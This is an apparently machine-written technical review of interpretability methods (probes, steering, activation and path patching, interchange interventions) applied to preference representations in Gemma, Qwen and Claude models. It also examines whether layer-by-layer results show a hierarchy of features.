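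The early and late probes may detect different properties. The probe directions from layers 2 to 17 are nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 onward, and a probe trained on an early layer predicts poorly when applied to a late one. From about layer 26 onward, the directions are similar to one another. One could test the layer 2 probe on a topic left out of its training. If its correlation fell sharply from 0.6, it was probably detecting topics.

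#### Why steering works earlier than patching

Steering changed activations at the tokens of the two tasks, while patching changed them at the end-of-turn token, which receives information from the task tokens. This may explain why steering works best around layer 23 and patching works only from layer 28. Gilg and colleagues share this interpretation, in which steering acts before information about the choice collects at the end-of-turn token.

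The lower edge of the steering window is less certain than the upper one. At each layer, the researchers added a direction learned at the end-of-turn token to the task tokens. Steering at layer 10 may have failed because this was the wrong direction for those tokens at that depth, even if they already contained a valuation. Patching the task tokens would avoid this problem because it copies the whole state. In later layers the direction is stable, so steering probably fails there because the information about the tasks has already moved to later tokens.

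#### Why removal changes so little

Suppose ten directions each add 0.3 to the margin for the poem, for a total of 3. Removing one leaves 2.7, and the model still chooses the poem. Steering can lower that same direction's contribution by 6, which makes the margin −3 and reverses the choice. A single direction can therefore control a choice that doesn't depend on it, because steering can push the direction outside its normal range.

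Gemma seems to have several such directions. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from saved activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first on tasks like those in training, but did much worse on topics left out of training. The second direction also tracked the preferences of other personas, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first. Later layers might also make up for a removed direction through self-repair.

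Removing a random direction as a control changed between about 3 and 25% of choices, which is puzzling because removing the preference direction changed fewer. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction overlaps with some of the directions the model uses. But by the same reasoning, removing the preference direction should change at least as many choices.

The size of the two changes may explain the result better. Removal takes out only the state's component along a direction. Gemma's states have 5,376 dimensions, so a random direction typically accounts for about $1/\sqrt{5376}$, or 1.4%, of a state's length. If the preference direction accounts for less, removing it disturbs the state less than removing a random direction does. Steering at full strength adds 6%, whatever the state contained before. Reporting the normal range of $w \cdot h$ would show how far steering goes beyond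 it. Removing several directions together would test whether the choice depends on them as a group.

The two experiments used different measures, which could explain why removing a random direction changed so many choices while steering with one had no effect. The researchers counted every choice that changed after removal, but for steering they measured whether choices moved towards the steered task, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

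### An accurate probe that did not steer

Gilg and colleagues also tried steering in Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model. At layer 38 of 48, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.946, compared with 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. But going from negative to positive steering raised the share of choices for the steered task by only 0.06, versus 0.94 in Gemma.

This pilot used ten pairs of tasks, which is too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero but enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested. Much stronger steering at layer 38, with an added vector up to twice as long as a typical state, produced effects between 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear trend.

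Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and that steering tends to be weaker in such models. The choice of layers may matter as much. In Gemma, steering worked mainly between 27 and 42% of the way through the network. The Qwen pilot tested layers at depths of 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90%, none of them in that range. The stronger steering was at a depth of 79%, where steering doesn't work in Gemma either. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a readable layer need not be steerable, but it doesn't show that Qwen lacks a steerable layer.

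Other work suggests that the best layer can't be carried over from one model to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two patching-based methods on up to 36 models. One method, called task vectors, saves a state from a prompt with worked examples and patches it into a prompt without any, to see whether the model still performs the task. Even with the best layer chosen for each combination of model and task, the method reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 35% of combinations. The best layer varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

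The best layer for steering can also depend on the behaviour researchers measure. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B with risk-taking vectors derived in three ways. When the model chose between gambles, the three kinds of vector worked best at layers 41, 39 and 39 of 42. When it rated the risk of events such as cheating in an exam, the best layers were 2, 28 and 8.

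This late in the network, a steering vector can act almost directly on the letters "A" and "B". Unless the risky gamble appears equally often under each letter, the effect of a vector that only makes one letter more likely could look like a change in attitude to risk. The early and late peaks may therefore reflect different effects, and neither necessarily marks where the model stores a preference for risk.

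### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, report an even larger gap between what a probe can read and what an intervention can change. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it each number was worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. These prompts gave the intensity either as a rating from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild".

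Without the extra sentence, the model chose 3 in all 50 trials. With pain, it chose 2 about 99% of the time. With pleasure, it chose 2 in 98% of trials when the prompt gave a number, but almost always stayed with 3 when the prompt used words.

A probe at the last token separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even after layer 0, the first layer. Replacing the last token's state at layer 15 with an average over all pain prompts or all pleasure prompts changed the margin between "2" and "3" by 0.00. Removing the direction that separates pain from pleasure lowered the margin only from 1.25 to 1.125. In layer 14, replacing the output of one attention head at a time with an average changed the margin by at most 0.063, and replacing the outputs of all 16 heads together changed it by 0.188.

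The design doesn't allow us to conclude that the model represents pain and pleasure without using them in its choice, although these figures could suggest it. The probe's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems.

#### What the probe could read

The pain prompts contain the word "pain" and the pleasure prompts the word "pleasure". Attention in the first layer can carry that difference to the last token, so a probe there could tell the prompts apart even if the model didn't represent valuation. To check for this, Bianco and Shiller trained a classifier on word counts alone. It scored 0.259 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they reversed its ranking to get 0.741. A classifier with access to the words "pain" and "pleasure" should have separated the prompts perfectly, so this control was probably faulty.

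The researchers also scored the probe on the same prompts they used to train it. Ten numbers and eight descriptions for each sensation give only 36 different prompts, while each state contains thousands of values. A linear classifier can usually separate so few examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

#### Why the swap did nothing

Pain makes option 3 less attractive and pleasure makes option 2 more attractive, so both push the model from 3 towards 2. When the prompts used numbers, the model nearly always chose 2 in both conditions, so swapping a pain state for a pleasure state should change little, even if the model relies on that state completely. Bianco and Shiller suggest using donors matched for intensity, but a matched pair can have the same problem. A prompt without pain or pleasure would be a better donor, because the model then chooses 3.

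Averaging the states is also a problem because the average of the states for mild and excruciating pain may be unlike either one, and because averaging mixes prompts that use numbers with prompts that use words.

The study also covers only the first 16 of 42 layers. Layers 14 and 15, described as "late" in the study, are little more than a third of the way through the network. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the end-of-turn token had almost no effect at that depth. So a null result at layer 15 would be unsurprising even with a good donor, and the obvious next step is to repeat the swap in the other 26 layers.

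The effects of single heads may be too small to interpret. Every margin in the swapping experiments is a multiple of 0.0625, which suggests that the model ran with low numerical precision. A difference of 0.063 would then be the smallest change the experiment could record.

Steering had a larger effect. Adding the direction to the attention output of layer 14 moved the margin by about 2 either way, but this took very large vectors, and small ones did almost nothing. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 13 had the opposite effect. The experiments show that adding a large vector can change the answer, but not whether the model normally uses this direction to choose.

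### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used directions that they had derived without any data on preferences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's states over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.

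They then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared the logits of "A" and "B". From these choices, they gave each activity an Elo score, like the ratings of chess players. On the usual scale, the scores $E_A$ and $E_B$ predict

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}.$$

Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while helping someone to defraud elderly people scored 583.

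The vectors predicted these preferences. The strength of the "blissful" vector on the words of each activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and the correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, they added one vector at a time to the tokens of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, raising one by 212 points would increase its chance of being chosen over the other from 50% to 77%, and lowering it by 303 would reduce that chance to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering.

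The researchers steered several layers at once, describing them only as the middle layers. When they repeated the tests at other depths, the vectors predicted preferences about equally well throughout, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle. In Claude, as in Gemma, preferences can therefore be read in many more layers than those where steering works. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may detect the emotional tone of each activity and favour the more positive one.

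Part of the shift in preferences under steering may have occurred because the model had lost track of what the activity was. When the researchers steered the model with the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 and asked it to describe defrauding the elderly, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the description was about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. The main preference experiment also used 0.5, which means adding a vector half as long as a typical state. The paper plots the effect at other strengths, and the results for weaker steering are better evidence about preferences.

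### A valuation or a description that goes with it

A direction that predicts and changes choices may be a valuation, or it may describe a property that preferred options tend to share, such as a harmless purpose or a cheerful tone.

Steering alone can't show whether the direction represents the model's preference or an option's tone. If it represents tone, steering makes fraud look like a kindness, and the model then prefers it for the same reason it prefers other kindnesses. Claude's descriptions fit the tone explanation well. A better test changes the model's preferences while keeping the options the same.

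Gilg and colleagues tested an "evil" persona, which reversed the Gemma probe's ranking of harmless and harmful replies. It didn't reverse the text encoder's ranking, but it shrank the harmless replies' lead from 3.23 points to 1.01. They also tried Aura, a persona of an AI that claims to have subjective experience. Aura narrowed the gap in the Gemma probe's scores without reversing it, so adding a persona isn't enough to cause the reversal.

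This is good evidence that the direction doesn't only describe the task. But the gap in scores cleanly reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of a reply that had already complied with the request. At the end of the user's message, Gemma's gap shrank towards zero without changing sign, and Qwen's did the same at both positions. The evidence for a valuation is therefore weaker at the end of the user's message, which matters most here because the researchers trained Gemma's probe there and patching there changed Gemma's choices.

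The text encoder isn't a perfect control either. Gilg and colleagues trained its probe on the same utilities, so the probe may have learned something about value as well as content. Its ranking of true and false statements also reversed when a prompt instructed the model to lie.

#### Value or fit with the persona

Another possibility is that the direction represents how well a task suits the character in the prompt. A harmful request suits an evil character, so a direction for this property would also reverse. Gilg and colleagues argue against the related idea that the direction makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. They steered the evil persona into choosing harmless tasks, whereas following the prompt more closely should have favoured harmful ones. Across six personas, steering raised the share of choices for the steered task from about 5% to 95%.

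This rules out a direction that only increases obedience, but not one that marks individual tasks as suitable. Adding such a direction to a harmless task would make the task seem to suit the evil character, who would then choose it. But it isn't clear how different this is from a valuation. If a model's preferences depend on the character it plays, what suits that character may be much the same as what the model prefers.

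More detailed tests also fit a valuation that depends on context. Using the biographies that differed in one sentence, the researchers compared the probe's scores on 50 tasks when the character liked a subject and when the character disliked it. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the difference was largest for the task about that subject. In another test, the prompt stated a love or hatred of something like cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about it. The change in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with the change in the model's choices.

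The probe did much worse when training, rather than a prompt, had changed the preferences. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist. A probe trained on the original assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, whereas in Gemma, probes trained on one prompted persona and tested on another usually reached 0.4 to 0.7. Either the fine-tuning created a partly new representation of preference, or the original probe had been picking up something more specific to the assistant. The evidence for a valuation is therefore strongest in Gemma, with personas set by a prompt.

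Patching could test the two readings more directly. A researcher could run the same two tasks with and without the evil persona, then copy the states at the task tokens from the persona run into the other run. A second patch would copy only the part of each state that lies along the preference direction. If this smaller patch had most of the full patch's effect, a change in valuation would be a likely explanation. If it had little effect, the full patch must work mostly through other information, such as a description of the persona.

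### Where to patch and where to edit

A similar question arose several years earlier in research on factual knowledge, where Meng and colleagues had used patching to choose which layers' weights to edit to change a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works for individual facts, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer they could restore by patching feed-forward blocks around a given layer, and how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact with a false one.

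The patching results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for edits in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

The edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so the patching results had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the patching results added at most 3.2 percentage points.

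They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model adds at other layers. In their view, patching shows which states carry a fact while the model runs, which doesn't necessarily show where to change the weights. The patching results may therefore be correct but a poor guide to editing.

Later studies have found that whether patching identifies the best places to edit depends on the method and the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that editing facts about athletes did less damage to the model's other abilities when the researchers selected the components by hand than when they used patching to select them. *Behemoth* (2026), which uses synthetic data, reports that patching identified the best places for the kind of edit that Meng and colleagues developed. For ordinary fine-tuning, the last blocks were better, but patching didn't identify them.

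*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in missing words instead of always writing the next one. The correlation across layers between patching effect and editing success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where patching had lost much of its effect. These figures compare whole layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Patching may therefore identify a good range of layers to edit on average without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

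Some researchers still use patching to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. Researchers have to choose the layers separately for each version of a model, because instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. Someone who wanted to change Gemma's preferences by training should also try layers outside the range where patching works, and compare the results.

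## What a layer-by-layer result can say about a hierarchy of features

It is tempting to read a patching curve that is flat in early layers and rises in the middle as evidence of a feature hierarchy. This reading combines three claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Abstract features become readable in later layers than simple ones | Train probes for both at every layer |
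| Abstract features affect the answer in later layers than simple ones | Patch or steer both at every layer |
| The model computes the abstract features from the simple ones | Change a simple feature, and check whether the abstract one changes and the answer changes because of it |

Only the last claim describes a hierarchy in the full sense. Suppose a model works out a task's tone by layer 5 and its value by layer 15, both directly from the words. The value then becomes readable and affects the answer at later layers than the tone does, even though the model didn't use the tone to compute it.

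Probes can also miss a hierarchy. A model might compute a task's value from the task's tone and topic at layer 15, but a probe could already predict that value at layer 2 because certain words are common in tasks the model prefers.

### The language pipeline in BERT

The best-known case for ordered layers concerns grammar. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT represents linguistic information in the same order that older language software usually processed it. That software labelled each word's part of speech, analysed the structure of the sentence, worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing.

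For each of eight labelling tasks, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the task's expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what) and coreference. The order was roughly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

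An expected layer is an average, so the probe may not improve at that layer at all. If a probe improves by ten points at layer 2 and by ten more at layer 8, the expected layer is 5. In the larger BERT, the probes could label most examples correctly within the first seven layers, and Tenney and colleagues suspected that shallow cues were enough for the easy examples.

Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after they had identified it as the thing that got "smoked". Identifying the word's role, which usually comes later, had apparently helped to correct the earlier label. BERT can make this correction at "Toronto" itself because each token attends to the whole sentence. In a decoder, later words such as "playoffs" can't change the state at "Toronto",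 so any correction that relies on them has to happen at a later token.

Two years later, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) challenged the interpretation of these results in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They repeated the measurements for seven tasks and sorted the examples by how many tokens a model must consider to find the label. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than the names of people and places in every length range. But when they compared long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short names (three to five tokens), the order reversed. They could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by changing the mixture of lengths.

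Abstract features usually depend on more text than simple ones, which is a serious problem for any claim that abstract features appear in later layers. One word can reveal a task's tone, but comparing two tasks requires information from most of the prompt. A probe might therefore find tone early and the comparison late only because information from distant tokens takes more layers to gather. A fairer study would compare features that depend on similar stretches of text.

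### Stages in newer models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that language models process text in four broad stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units. The next layers refine features of the task and of the people or things in the text. In the second half of the network, the hidden states align more closely with possible next words. The last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

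The same study has evidence against a strict order. When Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy. If every layer depended on the exact output of the one before, accuracy should have fallen much further. But swapping neighbours moves each layer by only one place, so the models could still have broad stages of ten layers or so.

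Another study, posted on an online forum, looked for abstraction more directly. The researcher gave Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to read properties from the model's states, such as whether the object is edible. Properties of single items were most readable in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, were most readable in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between four items ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken") in layers 10 to 15.

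Other results in the same study complicate this picture. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the readability of relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. When the researcher added about 100 words of filler after the items and read the state at the last filler word, the same information became most readable in deeper layers, although it was no more abstract. Slobodkin and colleagues had described this problem, and it could explain part of the main result, since an analogy between four items takes more words than a single item.

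All of this evidence concerns what can be read from the model's states, and information that can be read doesn't necessarily affect the output. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a readout from the states at up to 12 tokens at the end of an agent's reasoning predicted how decisively the agent would choose its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Steering those states towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. Replacing the full states at all of these tokens redirected 20.8% of choices at the best layer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the readout predicted how decisive the agent was, while the interventions tried to change which action it took.

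Even for a single concept, the layer where it is clearest may not be the layer where removing it has the largest effect. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, removed concepts such as negation from 26 models and measured how well the states still separated each concept from its opposite. In 304 of 442 cases, removing a concept just after the layers where it was clearest reduced this separation more than removing it at the clearest layer. Measuring this internal separation is a weaker test than measuring changes in the model's answers, though.

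### Evidence against a simple ladder of layers

A transformer can detect some broad properties of a text in its first layer. In GPT-2 small, several attention heads in that layer produce something close to a weighted summary of the surrounding text, according to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025). Neurons in the same layer's feed-forward block take this summary as input, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. No single word defines that property. The model probably detects it by adding up many small clues from spelling and vocabulary, so a property can depend on a lot of text without requiring many layers.

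The features that layers write may also change less with depth than a hierarchy would suggest. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

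If a vector means "harmful" at both layer 10 and layer 30, the layers are not separate levels that each represent features in their own way. A late layer can write a simple feature, and a much later layer can read a feature from layer 10 without converting it. There could still be a hierarchy, because a neuron in layer 30 may activate only when several earlier features occur together. The change in Gemma's preference direction between early and late layers is also compatible with vectors keeping their meaning, since the probes may have read different properties at different depths.

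An early feature can also affect a later one that isn't built from it. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 2 models represent instructions. They used pairs of prompts with the same query but different instructions, such as to state an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. They saved the state at the last token of the instruction and copied it into a prompt that had only a filler token before the query. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking, so the saved state contained usable information about the instruction before the model had processed any query.

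The researchers then traced which attention heads connected the instruction to the answer in a model with 1 billion parameters. For three of the four instructions they compared, the connections were nearly identical in layers 0 to 3 and diverged afterwards. They conclude that the early representation determines which later pathway handles the query. The evidence for this is weaker than for the patching result, because they followed only each head's strongest connection and did not intervene on the pathways.

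A preference could work similarly. The "evil" persona might switch the model from one way of valuing tasks to another, rather than supply a quantity that later layers add to a task's value. The later valuation depends on the persona in both cases, but only supplying a quantity fits the idea of building an abstract feature out of simpler ones.

### Two circuits with the same sweep

The residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers, so a successful patch at a late layer doesn't show that the model constructed the preference there. A failed patch at an early layer also has several possible causes. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *RESAE* that autoencoders trained on separate layers can use capacity to represent the same carried-forward information.

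Evidence for a hierarchy would be more persuasive if a simple feature affected the answer in early layers and an abstract one affected it in later layers. But this pattern can also arise when neither feature depends on the other, as two invented circuits show.

Both prompts offer the equation as Task A. Task B is "write a grim report" in the recipient prompt and "write a cheerful poem" in the donor prompt. The adjective's token contains a number $t$ for tone, and the noun's token contains a number $f$ for form. Both numbers are −1 in the recipient run and +1 in the donor run. The end-of-turn token contains a number $e$, which a researcher might take for the value of Task B.

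In the serial circuit, one attention head at layer 15 copies the tone to the end-of-turn token, and another copies the form directly to the last token. At layer 25, a head passes $e$ to the last token, where the two numbers add up to the margin for "B":

$$e = t, \qquad m = e + f.$$

The parallel circuit exchanges the two routes. The form goes to the end-of-turn token, and the tone goes directly to the last token:

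$$e = f, \qquad m = e + t.$$

The margin is −2 in the recipient run and +2 in the donor run in both circuits. A complete map of single patches gives identical results:

| Position patched | Layers | Recovery, serial | Recovery, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | Up to 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noun | Up to 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| End-of-turn token | 15 to 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 15 to 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
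| Last token | 25 onward | 1 | 1 |

All other patches recover nothing. Copying states from the recipient into the donor would not help, because the circuits only add numbers, which makes the scores the same in both directions.

In both maps, the tone affects the answer up to layer 14, and the end-of-turn value affects it from layer 15 to layer 24. This pattern doesn't establish that the model computes the value from the tone. The model does so in the serial circuit, but in the parallel circuit the end-of-turn value would be the same whatever the adjective was.

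Gemma's results and the order of the features in the altruism study both have this form. In Gemma, a steering window at the task tokens is followed by a patching window at the end-of-turn token. Neither sequence establishes that the later stage uses the earlier one.

### Patching one site while holding another

The two circuits give different results when the researcher intervenes at two sites in the same run. One method patches the adjective from the donor and holds the end-of-turn token at its recipient state, so no change in tone can pass through that token. Another patches both sites from the donor.

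| Intervention | Recovery, serial | Recovery, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective from the donor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adjective from the donor, end-of-turn token held at its recipient state | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjective and end-of-turn token both from the donor | 0.5 | 1 |

Holding the end-of-turn token fixed removes the whole effect of the tone in the serial circuit and none of it in the parallel one. In the serial circuit, patching both sites has no more effect than patching one, because both patches carry the same information. In the parallel circuit the patches carry different information, and patching both recovers the full margin.

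Now suppose a researcher tries this on a model like Gemma. In a constructed example, patching the tokens of both tasks at layer 20 gives a recovery score of 0.9. The researcher repeats the patch but resets the end-of-turn token to its recipient state at layer 30, and the score falls to 0.1. The share of the effect that passes through the second site is

$$\frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{held}}}{R_{\text{free}}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.89,$$

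or about 89%. The remaining 0.1 reaches the answer by other routes, for example if the last token attends directly to the tasks. In causal mediation analysis, the effect that remains when a mediator keeps its original value is the natural direct effect. Slobodkin and colleagues used the same idea when they compared two grammatical tasks while giving both the same mixture of lengths. For one pair of tasks, this changed the difference between their expected layers by 1.24 layers.

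Resetting the end-of-turn token at layer 30 alone can make the second site look less important than it is, for two reasons. Later tokens may already have read the donor's information from it in layers 21 to 30. From layer 31 onward, the end-of-turn token can attend to the patched tasks again and recover what the reset removed. Holding the token at its recipient state in every layer after 20 prevents both.

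The test needs two controls. First, holding the end-of-turn token in an ordinary recipient run should change nothing, because its states are already the recipient's. Second, holding a different token in the patched run, such as a word in the closing question, should leave the score near 0.9. If the score falls as much as it does when the end-of-turn token is held, the intervention may just be disturbing the model, or the information may take several routes.

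Even a share of 100% would not prove that the model computed something new between the two sites. The task tokens at layer 20 might already contain a finished valuation, which attention then copies to the end-of-turn token. To support a hierarchy, the researcher also has to show that the earlier site contains the features used to compute the valuation but not the valuation itself.

### Path patching

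Path patching turns the two-site test into a general method for testing routes through a network. The researcher chooses a sender, such as the adjective's token, and a receiver, such as the end-of-turn token or a single attention head. The procedure has three steps:

1. Save the sender's state from the donor run.
2. Run the recipient prompt with this state at the sender, while holding everything else between sender and receiver at its recipient value. Save the state that the receiver now computes.
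3. Run the recipient prompt again with no change to the sender. Insert the saved state at the receiver, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

In the serial circuit, the receiver computes an $e$ of +1, and inserting that value gives a recovery score of 0.5. In the parallel circuit, $e$ stays at −1 and the score is 0. Path patching measures the effect of a route on its own, whereas holding the end-of-turn token fixed measures the effect that remains when the route is blocked.

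There are too many routes to test them all. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs in which one head comes in a later layer than the other, even before the researcher chooses token positions. In practice, researchers first use ordinary patching to narrow the search to a few sites. They may also need to extend the software for preference data, since *reward-lens* leaves path patching between token positions for future work.

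Routes can also interact, as components do in the AND and OR cases. If the answer changes only when two routes both deliver the donor's information, each seems to carry 100% of the effect, and if either route is enough, each seems to carry 0%. Path patching helps detect these interactions. If the effects of the routes in the constructed example add up, patching the route through the end-of-turn token should recover 0.8, the same amount that holding it removed. Any other result points to an interaction.

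Interactions of this kind seem to be common. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied why a small Qwen model does better on word problems when it reasons step by step. Patching one attention head at a time produced no meaningful shift towards the step-by-step run, so they patched groups of heads together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched instruction states at one or two layers and found that the best pairs of layers had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

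Part of that surplus may come from their main measure, the reciprocal of the right answer's rank. If each of two patches raises the answer from rank 50 to rank 10, each gains 0.08. If both together raise it to rank 1, the gain is 0.98, even if their effects on the logits only add up. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in the logits, so the measure is unlikely to explain the whole surplus. Their choice of pairs may also contribute, because they tested the pairs that had scored highest, which favours pairs with a large joint effect.

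Another problem is that in a run with held states, the last token attends to task tokens from the donor and to an end-of-turn token that still reflects the recipient's tasks. No real prompt produces this combination. Poduval and colleagues also warn that replacing the states of several layers at once, as holding many layers does, can have effects that single-layer results don't predict.

### Interchange interventions

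Path patching tests a route through the model, but a hierarchy also implies something about what the model computes along that route. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions, which can test this. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, proposes where the network stores each of the algorithm's intermediate values, and swaps the network's states at those locations between runs. If the algorithm is right, it predicts the network's answer after every swap.

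*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If the model identifies the country and then looks up its capital, replacing the state at "Germany" with one from "France" should produce "Paris". Across 12 base models, swapping in the same model's state for the other country worked in a median of 55% of cases. The state often determines the country, but if the model used only this state to look up the capital, the swap would have worked every time.

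An algorithm for preferences might first compute a value for each task and then compare the two:

$$V_B = t + f, \qquad m = V_B - V_A.$$

It predicts that tasks with equal values are interchangeable once the model has computed $V_B$. A grim poem and a cheerful report both have a value of zero, because −1 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0. If the end-of-turn token contains only the finished value, copying its state from either task's run should give the same margin. In the serial circuit above, the two states would instead be −1 and +1, because the token contains only the tone. The test would therefore show that the end-of-turn number is not yet a valuation of the whole task, which the two-site test could not show.

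With a real model, the researcher could find tasks that have equal fitted utilities but little else in common. If the features form a hierarchy, swapping the tasks' activations at the early site should change descriptions of the task, such as its topic, and swapping them at the later site should leave the choice unchanged. Both results together would be much better evidence for a hierarchy than the position of a peak. Patches at Gemma's end-of-turn token flipped far fewer choices when the recipient's tasks were unrelated to the donor's. This already counts against the simplest version of the hierarchy, in which that token contains only a finished comparison between two values.

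Several algorithms can pass the same test. If a value is the sum of tone, form and length, a model could add tone and form first, or form and length first. Both orders give the same total, so swapping the total can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the researcher has to find the partial sum, but a very flexible method might appear to find either one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite Sutter and others, who warn that tests of this kind are unreliable without strong assumptions about how models encode features.

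Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* approximates a state as a sum of contents, each bound to a role:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i,$$

followed by a linear map. Here $f_i$ might stand for "linguist" and $r_i$ for "subject of the sentence". From this one approximation, the researchers constructed linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches that worked about as well as the usual versions. They tested it on short number sequences and sentences with a fixed structure, so it may not cover long prompts. But if several methods work because of the same underlying structure, their agreement at a given layer says little about how the model produced that structure, or in what order.

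### Testing the route in a model's preferences

None of the preference studies described here appears to include a two-site test, though other studies may. Gilg and colleagues propose a route from the task tokens to the end-of-turn token, but they support it by comparing the layers where each intervention works. Bianco and Shiller swapped and steered states in Gemma-2-9B without tracing a route between two sites. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applied steering layer by layer to choices about time in Qwen3-32B.

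Testing the route in Gemma would require few new tools. A researcher could steer the two tasks at layer 23, where steering works best, and keep the end-of-turn token's states at their unsteered values from layer 24 onward. If steering no longer changed the choices, its effect must pass through that token. The patching results suggest the effect would drop only partially, since replacing the end-of-turn state at every layer flipped only a little over half of the choices. Steering also avoids the problem that the words of the two tasks don't line up when their order is switched.

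This would test the route from valuation to choice. Testing the lower part of the hierarchy, from words and tone to valuation, requires an earlier pair of sites. A researcher could change "friendly" to "threatening" in one task by patching that word at an early layer, then hold the task's later states at their values from the unpatched run, but only along the preference direction. If the patch lost most of its effect, the word would influence the choice mainly through that direction. The loss might well be small, because Gemma made nearly the same choices after researchers removed the direction. If so, the next step would be to hold several preference-related directions at once.
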